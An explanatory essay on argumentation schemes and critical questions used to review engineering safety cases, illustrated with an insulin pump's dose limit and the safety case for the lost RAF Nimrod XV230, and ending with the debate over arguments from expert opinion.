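# Argumentation schemes and critical questions in safety arguments

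## What are a safety argument, an argumentation scheme and a critical question?

An argumentation scheme is a recurring pattern of inference, with premises, a conclusion and blanks to fill in. A familiar example is "An expert says that A, so A is probably true." Philosophers who study everyday reasoning attach a short list of critical questions to each scheme, and each question identifies one way such an argument can fail. For the expert scheme, one question is whether the person is an expert in the right subject. Engineers also reason in recurring patterns when they argue that an aircraft or a medical device is safe. Yuan and Kelly, in *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering* (2011), proposed that engineers name those patterns and use the matching questions in review.

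A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The safety argument is the part that connects the evidence to the claim of safety. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. It has since spread to many industries. The US Food and Drug Administration used to approve infusion pumps based on the manufacturer's development process. According to *Insulin Pump Software Certification*, this proved inadequate for most devices that depend on software, and the agency turned to assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases.

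### The pump that never exceeds its maximum dose

A portable insulin pump reads a blood sugar sensor, computes how much insulin the wearer needs and drives a tiny pump that delivers it. *An embedded control system for a personal insulin pump* explains that the program takes several readings and computes the dose from the current blood sugar level and the rate and direction of change. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Yuan and Kelly, who borrow the example from a textbook by Ian Sommerville, list eight hazards for the device, starting with insulin overdose.

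Suppose the developer claims that no single dose will exceed a fixed limit, maxDose. The lecture slides *Chapter 15 Dependability and Security Assurance* give three pieces of evidence for this: a line-by-line argument about the program, a report from a tool that inspected the program text without running it, and the results of 400 tests, all of which showed the program computing the dose correctly.

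Considering only the tests, the evidence is that 400 doses came out right, and the claim is that no dose will ever be too large. To get from this evidence to the claim, a reader needs a general rule, such as "a dose program that gives the right answer in a few hundred tests will not give a dangerous answer in use". The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called such a rule a warrant. Developers can easily leave it unwritten, because the step feels natural without it. The slides also leave room for a second rule, that the pump's motor delivers what the program orders. The argument needs this rule because the claim concerns the dose that the pump *delivers*, whereas the argument beneath it reaches a conclusion about the largest dose that the program can *compute*.

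Engineers usually draw safety arguments as diagrams, and two notations are common. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) came out of the University of York in the early 1990s; its current definition is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE) uses three kinds of node, which give it its name. The pump argument would look like this in each:

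| Part of the argument | Pump example | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | No single dose exceeds maxDose | A goal (rectangle) | A claim node |
| Evidence | Records of 400 correct tests | A solution (circle) | An evidence node |
| Rule that joins them | A program that passes such tests behaves the same way in use | An arrow from goal to solution | An argument node, with a side-warrant if the author writes one |

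The simplest GSN diagram therefore has no separate box for the rule. GSN has an element for describing an inference, the strategy (a parallelogram), but the standard allows it only between two goals, never directly above a solution. To show the rule, an author must add a lower goal, such as "all 400 tests gave a correct dose", attach the test records to it, and place a strategy between the two goals, perhaps with a justification beside it. CAE puts an argument node between claim and evidence by default. The side-warrant is a stated justification for that step, together with the conditions under which it holds.

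Neither notation provides a way to test whether the rule is good. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group states that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that the argument is true, and Yuan and Kelly complain that existing notations help engineers build arguments but give little help to anyone who wants to attack the assumptions.

### Deductive, statistical and presumptive support

Some kinds of argument rely on the rule more than others. The pump allows a comparison because its developer could support much the same claim in three ways.

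The line-by-line argument about the program is deductive. Just before the pump acts, the program compares the computed dose with two limits. It changes a dose below the minimum to zero, changes a dose above maxDose to maxDose, and leaves any other dose unchanged. If a dose larger than maxDose got through, it would have to take one of these three paths. But the paths end in zero, in maxDose, or in a value that the program has just checked is no greater than maxDose, so the program text rules out such a dose. Anyone who accepts the premises and still rejects the conclusion is being inconsistent. Later discoveries can show that a premise was false (the device may be running a different version of the program), but the conclusion would still follow from the premises.

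A statistical argument would treat the 400 tests as a random sample of the situations the pump will meet. If the program erred with probability p on each test, the chance of 400 correct results would be (1 − p)^400. For p = 0.0075, that chance is about 5 per cent. The developer can therefore say, with roughly 95 per cent confidence, that the program errs less often than once in 133 doses. This claim is much weaker than "never", but it is quantified, with a known margin of error. It holds only if inputs appear in the tests as often as they do in real use, and *Chapter 15 Dependability and Security Assurance* warns that nobody knows the pattern of use for a new system.

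An engineer often has neither a proof nor a proper sample, and so argues more loosely. For example, the engineer may argue that a program did well in its tests, that programs that pass tests like these generally work properly in use, and that this one can therefore be presumed to do so. Such an argument is presumptive, which means that its conclusion is acceptable for now but the engineer withdraws it if a good enough reason for doubt turns up. *Argumentation Schemes* (Walton, Reed and Macagno, 2008) gives the example of two hikers who see what look like bear tracks and conclude that a bear has passed. Pranksters might have planted the tracks, but the hikers are still right to presume that a bear made them if there is no sign of pranksters.

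A valid deductive argument stays valid whatever facts are added to it, but new information can defeat a presumptive argument. Adding "every test used a steady blood sugar level" to the engineer's loose argument may ruin it, even though all the original premises remain true. Presumptive arguments also differ from statistical ones, because the word "generally" in them is not based on a sample and has no error rate. That makes them easy to abuse. Walton and colleagues quote three writers on legal evidence who called presumptive arguments "necessary but dangerous".

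### From Aristotle's topics to a catalogue of 65

Schemes are a way to keep what is useful in such arguments while watching for the danger. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who collected common types of argument, called *topics*, as building blocks for debate. But his syllogism came to dominate logic, and the study of topics stayed in the background for about two thousand years. Meanwhile, logic textbooks classed many presumptive arguments, including appeals to experts, as fallacies.

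Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca brought many of these patterns back into view in *The New Rhetoric*, which appeared in English in 1969. One of theirs is the argument from waste: I have put so much into this that it would be a pity to stop. Arthur Hastings had by then worked out the format that later writers adopted. In a doctoral thesis at Northwestern University in 1963 he wrote out the premises and conclusion of each pattern, made one premise a warrant in Toulmin's sense, and added a set of critical questions. Few people took any notice for years. (Toulmin also had a strong influence on the early development of GSN, so the philosophers' schemes and the engineers' diagrams share an ancestor.)

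Douglas Walton adopted Hastings's format in 1996 to list twenty-six presumptive schemes, "depending on how you count them", as he and his co-authors later put it. Their 2008 book lists sixty-five, most of which they gathered from earlier literature. Yuan and Kelly's ten schemes for safety engineering, from 2011, follow the same format.

### Asking the way

One of the simplest schemes on Walton's list is argument from position to know. A traveller in a strange town asks a passer-by for the station, and she says that it is to the left. The traveller concludes that it is to the left. In its usual form the scheme runs:

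- Premise: source *a* is in a position to know about a subject that includes proposition A.
- Premise: *a* asserts that A is true.
- Conclusion: A may plausibly be taken to be true.

Three critical questions go with it:

- Is *a* in a position to know whether A is true?
- Is *a* an honest and reliable source?
- Did *a* assert that A is true?

The source only has to live nearby and need not be an expert. The scheme for expert opinion needs a longer list of critical questions because the listener must also judge the source's credentials.

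Two of the questions restate a premise as a question. If the passer-by is a tourist herself, or if she was pointing out a café, the argument loses one of its stated premises. Walton and Reed noticed this overlap in *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* (2002) and wondered whether the premise or the question was redundant.

The question about honesty tests whether the premises support the conclusion, not whether they are true. Suppose the passer-by does live round the corner and did say "left", but she enjoys misleading strangers. Both premises are true, and the station may even be on the left, but her word is no longer a reason to think so. Her dishonesty is an undercutting defeater, a fact that breaks the link between premises and conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. A rebutting defeater is evidence for the opposite conclusion, such as a street map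 that shows the station on the right. None of the three questions covers rebutting evidence, although a sensible traveller would also check the map.

The same three kinds of doubt apply to the pump. If the testers recorded only 380 results, the premise about 400 correct tests is false. If all 400 tests used steady blood sugar, the results stand, but they tell us little about a program whose answer depends on how fast the level is changing. This undercuts the inference from tests to use. A hospital log that shows a dose above maxDose would rebut the claim itself. The remedies are, respectively, to correct the record, run more tests, or fix the pump. GSN can mark the difference, since the 2021 standard lets a dashed "challenges" arrow point either at a box or at the link between two boxes. The standard's guidance adds that people too easily challenge sound evidence when the fault is in how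 it is used.

The distinction between rebutting and undercutting goes back to the philosopher John Pollock, but the vocabulary is less settled. In its guidance on challenges, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group uses "rebut" for a challenge that has its own supporting argument and "undercut" for a challenge from an item of evidence, whichever part of the case it targets. The group admits that another part of the standard uses the words differently.

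### What asking achieves

In *Questions, Arguments, and Natural Language Semantics* (2012), the computer scientist Adam Wyner writes that he thinks it is a category mistake to say that a critical question attacks an argument. He starts from a standard formal model in which an argument is a pair ⟨Φ, α⟩, where Φ is a consistent set of statements, all of them needed to derive the claim α. Another argument attacks this one when its claim contradicts α or a statement in Φ. In the semantics that Wyner adopts from linguistics, a yes/no question stands for the set of its possible answers, {φ, not-φ}. It is neither true nor false and has no negation, so it cannot contradict anything. The question "Is she honest?" therefore does not attack the traveller's argument, although the answer "She is not honest" may, provided that Φ contains the statement that she is honest.

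For this reason Wyner wants people to rewrite critical questions as explicit premises. Walton and Reed had already done this with the scheme for expert opinion, turning its six questions into six extra premises. They found that it worked, but they preferred to keep the questions separate because a list of questions helps someone who has a doubt but can't put it into words. Separate questions seem right for a human reviewer, but a program that has to compute which arguments to accept is better off with premises.

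Wyner deliberately leaves out the dialogue in which people ask questions. In that dialogue, a question can put the arguer under an obligation, though it is less clear how strong the obligation is. Walton and Reed wrote in 2002 that the argument defaults as soon as the respondent asks a matching question, and regains its weight only if the arguer answers it successfully. In the 2008 book, the argument defaults only if the arguer fails to answer adequately.

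Neither rule fits every question. If a companion asks the traveller "did she really say left?", the traveller must answer at once, because his case rests on her having said it and he is the one who heard her. But if the companion asks "is she honest?", the companion has to give a reason for doubt, for instance that the passer-by drives a taxi and is offering a lift. People ordinarily assume that strangers give directions in good faith, and they cannot check. If asking the question were enough to suspend the argument, a sceptic could suspend every argument from testimony that way. Carneades, a computational model of argument that Thomas Gordon, Henry Prakken and Walton published in 2007, makes this distinction by separating assumptions, which the arguer must defend once somebody questions them, from exceptions, which count only when somebody supports them.

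If a critic asks the pump's developer "how did you choose the test inputs?", the developer must answer immediately, because the argument depends on that choice and the developer made it. But a critic who asks "did the testers invent the results?" must offer some sign that they did. Safety review shifts part of the critic's burden back to the developer. The UK's Defence Standard 00-56, which Yuan and Kelly quote, calls for attempts to refute the evidence and arguments in a safety case throughout the life of the system, and for a record in the case of the search for counter-evidence. A developer working under that standard therefore cannot simply wait for a critic to raise an exception.

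## Which schemes have been proposed for safety arguments, and how would a reviewer use them?

Defence Standard 00-56 calls for attempts to refute a safety case, but a reviewer still has to decide what to ask. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, points out that standards often require assurance but offer little help in judging whether a case is robust enough. Yuan and Kelly offered ten schemes, with a total of 25 critical questions, for reviewers to draw on.

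They generalised the schemes from the engineering literature, and two of the schemes follow Kelly's 1999 doctoral thesis. They illustrated each scheme with an example, usually the insulin pump. They did not test the questions with reviewers, so their paper does not show how well the questions work in practice.

| Scheme | Premises | Conclusion | Critical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard avoidance | The developer has addressed all identified hazards of system X | X is acceptably safe | (1) How complete is the list of hazards? (2) How accurate is each entry? (3) Are the controls adequate? |
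| Functional decomposition | All safety-related functions of X are safe; no functions interact hazardously | X is acceptably safe | (1) Is the list of functions complete? |
| Probabilistic fault tree analysis | A fault tree gives hazard X the probability p | Hazard X has probability p | (1) Does the tree represent the causes of X accurately? (2) Are the root causes independent? (3) Is the probability for each root cause accurate? (4) Does the historical record support the result? |
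| Historical data | Source S puts the past rate of event E at X; the future rate of E is X, which some standard classes as P | The future likelihood of E is P | (1) How credible is S? (2) Does S agree with other sources? (3) Does X really amount to P? (4) How well does the past rate represent the future rate? (5) Have changes made past experience invalid? |
| Formal verification | A mathematical proof shows that X conforms to its safety specification | X conforms to its safety specification | (1) Did the analysts do the verification properly? |
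| Verification testing | Testing shows that X meets its safety specification | X meets its safety specification | (1) How rigorous is the testing? (2) Did the testers do it properly? |
| Validation testing | Testing under operating conditions shows that X is safe | X is safe | (1) How accurately does the assumed pattern of use reflect real use? (2) Is the testing statistically significant? (3) Did the testers do it properly? |
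| Diverse forms of evidence | Several items of evidence each support claim C | C | (1) Are the items independent of each other? |
| Redundancy | The design includes replicas of X for reliability | X is reliable | (1) Is the specification that the replicas share correct? (2) Does each replica have a different design? |
| Development process | The developers used a standard process for activity A | They carried out A properly | (1) Does the process apply to this situation? (2) Are the developers experienced enough? (3) Were they short of time or money? |

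A real safety case would combine several of these schemes. The developer could argue for the pump's top claim from hazard avoidance, with one premise for each of the eight hazards. To support the premise about overdose, the developer could argue from diverse forms of evidence, using a formal proof and the 400 tests. Each of these items has its own scheme. If a reviewer asks whether the testers did their work properly, the developer may reply that they followed a standard process, which gives the reviewer three more questions to ask.

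A short question can take a good deal of knowledge to answer, such as whether two items of evidence are independent. To judge this, Yuan and Kelly borrow a distinction from earlier work by Weaver and colleagues. Testing and static analysis are conceptually independent because only testing involves running the program. A human code review and an automated one have a weaker, "mechanistic" independence because they apply the same idea by different means. Even conceptually different methods can both give wrong results if they start from the same faulty data about the program.

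Some of the templates hide the step that most needs checking. Saying that testing *shows* a component meets its specification normally implies that it does meet it, so the wording already assumes the doubtful step from the runs the testers observed to the runs nobody has observed. Yuan and Kelly's pump example is better than their template because its premise reports only that no dose exceeded maxDose in 400 tests. A reviewer would do well to replace "shows" with a plain report of what happened before asking any questions.

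Other questions are hard to answer. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm. Crosswinds tilted the aircraft so that it touched down on one wheel instead of two, and a safety feature designed to prevent braking in the air delayed the brakes for about nine seconds. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, hit an earth bank and caught fire. Yuan and Kelly attribute the accident to an undiscovered hazard. Their question about whether the hazard list is complete is meant to expose such gaps. It could have prompted a more thorough search, but it would not have identified crosswinds as something to consider.

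### The loss of Nimrod XV230

Yuan and Kelly's most detailed example is a real disaster, the loss of the RAF Nimrod XV230. On 2 September 2006, the reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, examined the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel escaped into a compartment beside a fuel tank and ignited on a hot-air duct.

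BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, and the danger appeared in it as hazard H73. Yuan and Kelly reconstruct the reasoning behind its rating as an argument from historical data:

- Premise: in-service data put the past occurrence of fuel system leakage between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷.
- Premise: the potential occurrence of leakage is 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷, which qualifies as "Improbable".
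- Conclusion: the potential for fuel system leakage is Improbable.

They then pair each of the five questions with a criticism, most of them from Haddon-Cave's review. The last column below adds what a reviewer could have found out in 2004, before the accident.

| Question | Criticism | Could a reviewer have found this out in 2004? |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The incident database might not capture all minor fuel leaks | Yes, by asking which leaks crews had to report |
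| Consistency | Maintenance staff thought that couplings leaked far more often than the generic data suggested | Yes, by asking the maintenance staff |
| Qualification | A rate of 10⁻⁶ might still count as probable; numbers do not replace engineering judgement | There was nothing to find out, since the point applies to any such rating |
| Future | That something has not happened yet is no guarantee that it never will | Again nothing to find out, for the same reason |
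| Modification | Engineers had modified the Nimrod for in-flight refuelling | Yes, from the aircraft's own records |

The consistency question looks the most valuable. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that none of the operators or engineers at the Nimrod's home base had helped draw up the safety case, and that very few knew it existed. A reviewer who wanted a second source for the leak rate would have had to talk to them. The generic data also came from the MRA4, the Nimrod's planned replacement, so some of the figures apparently described a different aircraft.

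Later figures suggest that the rating was far off. From November 2006 crews had to report every leak, and within two years of the accident they had reported more than 300, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Nimrod Fuel Leaks*. Yuan and Kelly give no unit for the range in the safety case, but such rates are usually per flying hour. Twenty aircraft flying continuously for two years would log about 350,000 hours, and at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour we would expect less than one leak. The comparison is rough, because the later count includes trivial leaks that the safety case may have deliberately left out, but the gap is still very large.

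Yuan and Kelly say that if someone had asked the critical questions, H73 might not have received the wrong rating "and the accident might be avoided". Inquest evidence from the project team's leader, Air Commodore George Baber, partly supports them. Army Technology reported him as saying that the team had graded an explosion in the compartment as improbable, and that a higher grade would have led to further action. So a better answer about likelihood could have led to a repair.

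One reason for caution is that the leak rate may not have been the number that mattered. Haddon-Cave concluded that the most likely source of the fuel was an overflow during refuelling, with a leaking coupling second. Questions about leak records would not have led a reviewer to an overflow. The question about modifications would have, but the developer could have replied that British Aerospace fitted the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, so some fifteen years of the record already covered the modified aircraft. The more recent changes were the age of the fleet and how hard the RAF was flying it, and a reviewer would have had to read "modification" broadly to think of them. However, a repair that kept fuel away from the hot duct, or insulated the duct, might have protected the aircraft whatever the source of the fuel, so a reviewer who was wrong about the source could still have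 arrived at the right repair.

Hindsight is a further problem. Baber also told the inquest that the Nimrod would not have passed as safe had his team known in 2004 what they knew later, according to a press report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. The press report dates the grading meeting to August 2004. Three months later, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, and Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that nobody considered what this meant for the safety case. Asking five questions in August would not have caught the November rupture, so somebody would have had to ask them again afterwards.

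Yuan and Kelly chose their criticisms after Haddon-Cave had explained what went wrong, so the good match between questions and criticisms is a weak test. A fair test would give the 2004 safety case to reviewers who had never heard of XV230, with and without the list, and count how many flagged H73 and how many sound ratings they also flagged. The question about the future raises some doubt about every argument from historical data, good or bad, so it cannot distinguish H73 from the rest.

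The biggest obstacle was that hardly anyone was reviewing the work. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", H73 among them, and did not tell its customer how many there were. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Nobody could have questioned the argument from historical data about H73 at that stage, because it was made only later, when the project team rated the outstanding hazards itself. But a reviewer could have asked a much simpler question, whether BAE had controlled the hazards adequately, and found the problem by counting the open entries.

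Haddon-Cave also found a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This is the same argument from historical data, applied to the whole aircraft, but it was never written down, so a reviewer who worked only from the document could not have examined it. Yuan and Kelly's suggestion is believable if the reviewer had the time and standing to pursue the answers, neither of which a list of questions provides.

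### Reviewing one inference, step by step

Yuan and Kelly's schemes suggest a review procedure, though they do not set one out in full. A reviewer can try it on one of their examples, in which a developer argues that the pump's tests were all done properly because they followed ASTM D1585, a guide for "Integrity Testing of Porous Medical Packages".

1. **Isolate one inference.** The reviewer picks a single claim and whatever directly supports it. Here the claim is that the testers carried out all the pump's tests properly, and the support is that they used the guide.
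2. **Name the scheme.** The word "tests" might suggest verification testing. But the conclusion concerns how people did a job, not what the pump does, so the scheme is argument from development process.
3. **Fill in the missing premises.** The argument needs the guide to cover the tests in question. It also needs the testers to have actually followed the guide, and it assumes that people who follow it generally test well.
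4. **Ask each question.** Does the process apply to this situation? The title of the guide concerns packaging, whereas many of the pump's tests concern doses. Are the testers experienced enough, and were they short of time or money? The argument gives no information on either.
5. **Record the answer, or an open defeater.** The mismatch between guide and tests goes down as an undercutting defeater, since the testers may still have done excellent work. The other two questions stay open until the developer answers them.

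The developer can now cite a more suitable standard or produce the test procedures. Any answer may contain a new inference. If the developer replies that the testers have ten years' experience, the reviewer can ask what they have experience of, and start again at the first step. In practice the reviewer has to stop somewhere, so it makes sense to question most thoroughly the inferences whose failure would do the most harm.

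Yuan and Kelly use this argument to illustrate the scheme and do not mention that it fails the first question on their list. This is mildly encouraging for the method, because asking the question exposes a flaw that readers could easily miss.

The procedure works better with two people than with one. Yuan and Kelly propose that one party defend the argument and another attack it, under rules that limit which moves each may make and require a record of what each has accepted. They developed the idea into a model for safety review in a follow-up paper, *Argument-based approach to computer system safety engineering* (2012).

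### Where to keep the answers

If nobody records the answers to the critical questions in the safety case, the next reviewer has to work them out again. GSN has places for them. A strategy can name the scheme, a justification beside it can defend the inference, and context or assumption elements can hold background such as the hazard list. A sample diagram in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) attaches the assumption "All hazards are completely and correctly identified" to an argument over hazards. This deals with two of the three questions on hazard avoidance, but only by declaring that the answers are favourable. To support the assumption, the developer must add claims about how the team searched for hazards, and the diagram then mixes claims about the pump with claims about people and documents.

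Hawkins and colleagues propose separating the safety argument from the confidence argument. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its parts, while the confidence argument gives reasons to believe the safety argument. An assurance claim point, drawn as a small black rectangle on a link in the GSN diagram, connects the two. The link can be between a claim and its subclaims, between the argument and its context, or between a claim and its evidence.

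The critical questions correspond fairly well to doubts about context, evidence and inference. A reviewer questions the context by asking whether the hazard list is complete, the evidence by asking whether a leak database is credible, and the inference by asking whether past leaks predict future ones.

The confidence argument for an inference gives reasons to believe the inference, shows that the developer has looked for gaps in what is known, and gives reasons to accept the gaps that remain. A gap may be acceptable because counter-evidence is unlikely to exist or would do little to weaken the rest of the safety argument. The confidence argument for an item of evidence or context is similar, but it addresses separately whether the item is trustworthy and whether it is appropriate to the claim.

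For the insulin pump, for instance, Hawkins and colleagues ask whether a word processor might have corrupted the design document. They answer that nobody has reported such faults in the tool, and that tests on the finished pump would reveal an error in the document anyway. They also consider whether patients might tamper with the pump, and answer that nobody has reported tampering and that the pump's own checks would very probably detect it. Both appeals to a lack of reports are themselves arguments from historical data, so a reviewer could ask, as with the Nimrod's leak records, whether anybody would have reported the problem.

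The template has the developer identify the gaps, but it does not list the gaps that a given kind of inference tends to have. Critical questions could supply that list. A developer who argues from historical data could start with Yuan and Kelly's five questions, answer those that have answers, and record the rest as gaps to justify.

This approach requires more documentation. The top level of the pump argument has five assurance claim points, and a partial expansion of one hazard adds another five. Hawkins and colleagues concede that it may not be possible to cover every point in a large safety case, and suggest starting with the parts that matter most to risk reduction. In their early experience, the core safety argument became smaller and clearer, but they do not report whether the same was true of the two arguments combined. This is a serious concern, given that Haddon-Cave complained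 of safety cases padded for their "thud factor" and of GSN drawings yards long.

### CAE building blocks

In CAE, the author of a case does some of this work while writing it. In 2014 Robin Bloomfield and Kateryna Netkachova described five building blocks for CAE arguments, each of them a standard kind of step with a side-warrant to justify it. They did not take them from Walton's catalogue. On the pump the blocks might look like this:

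| Block | What the step does | Pump example | What the side-warrant has to justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Derives a claim about a whole from claims about its parts | The pump is safe because each of eight hazards is under control | The eight hazards cover everything that matters, including combinations |
| Substitution | Carries a claim over from one object or property to an equivalent one | The delivered dose stays below the limit because the computed dose does | The motor delivers what the program orders |
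| Concretion | Replaces a vague claim with a precise one | "Acceptably safe" becomes a maximum rate of overdose | The precise claim captures what the vague one meant |
| Calculation | Computes a value from other values | The risk of power failure follows from the failure rates of two batteries | The formula applies, for instance because the batteries fail independently |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim directly to evidence | All 400 tests gave a correct dose, according to the test records | The records are genuine and say what the claim says |

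The blocks classify steps by how one claim relates to the next, while Yuan and Kelly classify them mainly by subject matter, such as testing, history or process. One of their schemes can therefore require several blocks. The Nimrod argument requires three: evidence incorporation to get from the incident records to a past leak rate, substitution to get from the past rate to the future rate, and concretion to connect the number with the word "Improbable".

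Each of Yuan and Kelly's five questions then applies to one step of the argument. The questions about source and consistency concern the evidence step, those about the future and about modifications concern the substitution, and the one about qualification concerns the concretion. An author who wrote a side-warrant for each step would have had to state that the fleet's future would resemble its past. Yuan and Kelly's template puts that assumption inside a premise, where it is easier to miss.

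A side-warrant can be explicit and still be wrong. "The aircraft has not changed in any way that matters" has the right form for a side-warrant, and a tired reviewer might accept it. The building block requires the author to say why the step holds, but it does not list the ways that steps from past to future tend to fail. In this respect the two methods look complementary, because blocks make the steps explicit and critical questions test what the author has written.

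### What standards ask of reviewers

Challenging an argument is better established in current standards and guidance than using the schemes is. Version 3 of the GSN standard includes a "challenges" arrow, but the standard defines a notation, and the reviewer decides what to challenge.

The SCSC guidance applies the same general tests to every argument, whether it rests on a proof or on thirty years of service. Evidence should be relevant and trustworthy, competent people should have compiled or approved it, and arguments should withstand reasonable criticism. The guidance also warns that claims still lacking evidence can become self-fulfilling prophecies unless someone looks for counter-evidence. It includes one paper on arguing for and against a claim, during writing or review, and another on separating arguments about risk from arguments about confidence, much as Hawkins and colleagues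 proposed.

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, comes closer to a list of questions. It requires a safety case and provides long lists of prompts, or points that the safety case's author has to consider, along with common pitfalls. The prompts are organized by subject, such as sensing, machine learning or maintenance, rather than by pattern of inference. A prompt can remind an author that sensors degrade with age, but the five questions on historical data would be more useful for checking whether two years of records from newer sensors support a claim about older ones.

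## When does an expert's judgement support a safety claim?

When a reviewer asks whether a hazard list is complete, the developer can rarely answer with a measurement. A more likely answer is that an experienced analyst drew up the list and is satisfied with it. This is an argument from expert opinion, a close relative of the traveller's argument from position to know. Yuan and Kelly reproduce the scheme from a 1997 book by Walton:

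- Premise: source E is an expert in a subject that includes proposition A.
- Premise: E asserts that A is true.
- Conclusion: A is plausibly true.

The scheme has six critical questions. The table below applies them to an analyst who vouches that the insulin pump's list of eight hazards is complete, and to an assessor who vouches that a colleague properly carried out the formal proof about maxDose.

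| Question | Analyst: "the hazard list is complete" | Assessor: "the proof is sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is E as an expert? | Has she analysed pumps before, and did hazards turn up later that she had missed? | Has he found errors in proofs of this kind? |
| Field: is E an expert in the field that A belongs to? | The list runs from flat batteries to infection and allergy. Does she know medicine as well as electronics? | He knows logic. Does he also know whether the formal model matches the real pump? |
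| Opinion: what did E say that implies A? | Did she say "there are no more hazards" or only "we found no more"? | Did he check every step, or only the method? |
| Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable? | Would another month of searching have delayed her own project? | Who pays him, and has he ever refused to sign? |
| Consistency: do other experts agree? | What do nurses and repair staff say? | Did a second analyst reach the same result? |
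| Backup evidence: does E's assertion rest on evidence? | Is there a record of how the team searched? | Can somebody else run the proof again? |

The backup evidence question is much easier to answer for a proof than for a hazard search, because another person or a program can check a proof line by line. A hazard search leaves minutes and worksheets, and even excellent minutes cannot show that nobody overlooked a hazard.

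Completeness is also harder to achieve than it sounds. Suppose the pump has eight hazards and the analyst has a 0.95 probability of spotting each one, independently of the others. She finds all eight with probability 0.95⁸, or about 0.66, so even a competent analyst would produce an incomplete list about one time in three.

### The answer to another scheme's question

Yuan and Kelly appeal to expert opinion in several of the answers they suggest to their critical questions, although it is not one of their ten schemes and they quote it only to explain what a scheme is. If a reviewer doubts the hazard list, they suggest that the developer can appeal to the engineers' experience and to standard techniques such as a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a structured search for ways a system might deviate from its intended behaviour. The developer can similarly support the list of safety-related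 functions by citing the experience of whoever compiled it. If a reviewer doubts that the analysts did a proof properly, the developer can use "argument from authority", which here means citing the analysts' experience. Yuan and Kelly suggest the same answer for both kinds of testing.

Half of the ten schemes can therefore rest on someone's expertise, even when the diagram of the safety case shows only a proof or a test report. A reviewer who classifies the visible step as formal verification asks that scheme's single question, hears that the analyst has fifteen years' experience, and moves on without asking the six questions that apply to this new argument from expertise.

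Asking those questions starts a regress. The analyst is credible because her head of department says so, and he is credible because a professional body has accredited him. Arguing from the development process instead does not necessarily help, because one of the critical questions for that scheme is whether the people involved were experienced enough. If the evidence of their experience is ten years of following the standard process, the argument is circular.

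*Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are still Weak* (Mizrahi, 2016) distinguishes trust in a person's judgement from trust that a professional followed a procedure. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi draws this distinction for another purpose, but it suggests how to make an expert's claim in a safety argument easier to check. Accepting "The proof is sound, in my opinion" requires the first kind of trust, while accepting "I ran the proof checker on the released version and it reported no errors" requires the second. The second statement describes an event that left traces, and the reviewer can check it by reading the log or running the checker again.

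In practice, the regress therefore stops when it reaches something the reviewer can check without relying on the same person's judgement. For a proof, this may take one step. For a hazard list, the reviewer might ask a separate team to analyse part of the pump without seeing the original list, then count the hazards the original missed. Some judgements can't be checked this way, and it is better to record them as assumptions, with the name of the person who made them, than to support them with another signature. A signature may be weak evidence, as with QinetiQ's sign-off on the Nimrod, which was given by people who had not read the reports.

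### Are arguments from expert opinion weak?

In *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments*, Mizrahi (2013) argues that an expert's word is a good reason to believe something only if it makes that thing significantly more likely to be true, and that research on experts shows it does not. He says nobody would trust a watch that was right 55 per cent of the time. His argument applies when one expert's word is the only reason offered. He sets aside appeals to agreement among experts, and experts who merely report what their field already knows.

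His evidence comes from other people's studies:

- Philip Tetlock collected predictions over many years from academics, economists, policymakers and journalists. They did only slightly better than chance and much worse than simple decision procedures.
- At Cook County Hospital, emergency staff who relied on their own judgement correctly diagnosed 75 per cent of the chest-pain patients who were having a heart attack. With a step-by-step procedure they reached 95 per cent. They were also 70 per cent better at recognising patients who were not having one.
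- In a 1999 study by Pamela Hinds, experts were worse than non-experts at predicting how novices would perform at tasks such as assembling a LEGO set.

The last result should worry anyone who asks a pump's designers how new wearers will handle it. But the evidence as a whole does not show that experts do no better than guessing. Mizrahi also cites an estimate that a doctor's diagnosis has a 1 in 12 chance of being wrong in a way that could seriously harm the patient. That is alarming, but picking diagnoses at random would be far worse. The hospital figures make a good case for procedures, but they show only that expert judgement can be improved on.

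*Throwing The Baby Out With The Water* (Seidel, 2014) replied that people who do no better than chance are not experts, even if others consider them experts. Seidel recognised the danger that no evidence could then count against expertise, and Mizrahi made that objection. Two of Seidel's other points are stronger. First, experts report established facts as well as making risky predictions, and a poor record at prediction is weak evidence about the accuracy of those reports. Second, nearly all of Mizrahi's studies come from politics, medicine, psychology and economics, where many causes interact, so it is unclear how far their findings apply to other fields. Mizrahi answered that some of his studies concern diagnoses and decisions, not predictions, and that Seidel must show why the fields differ.

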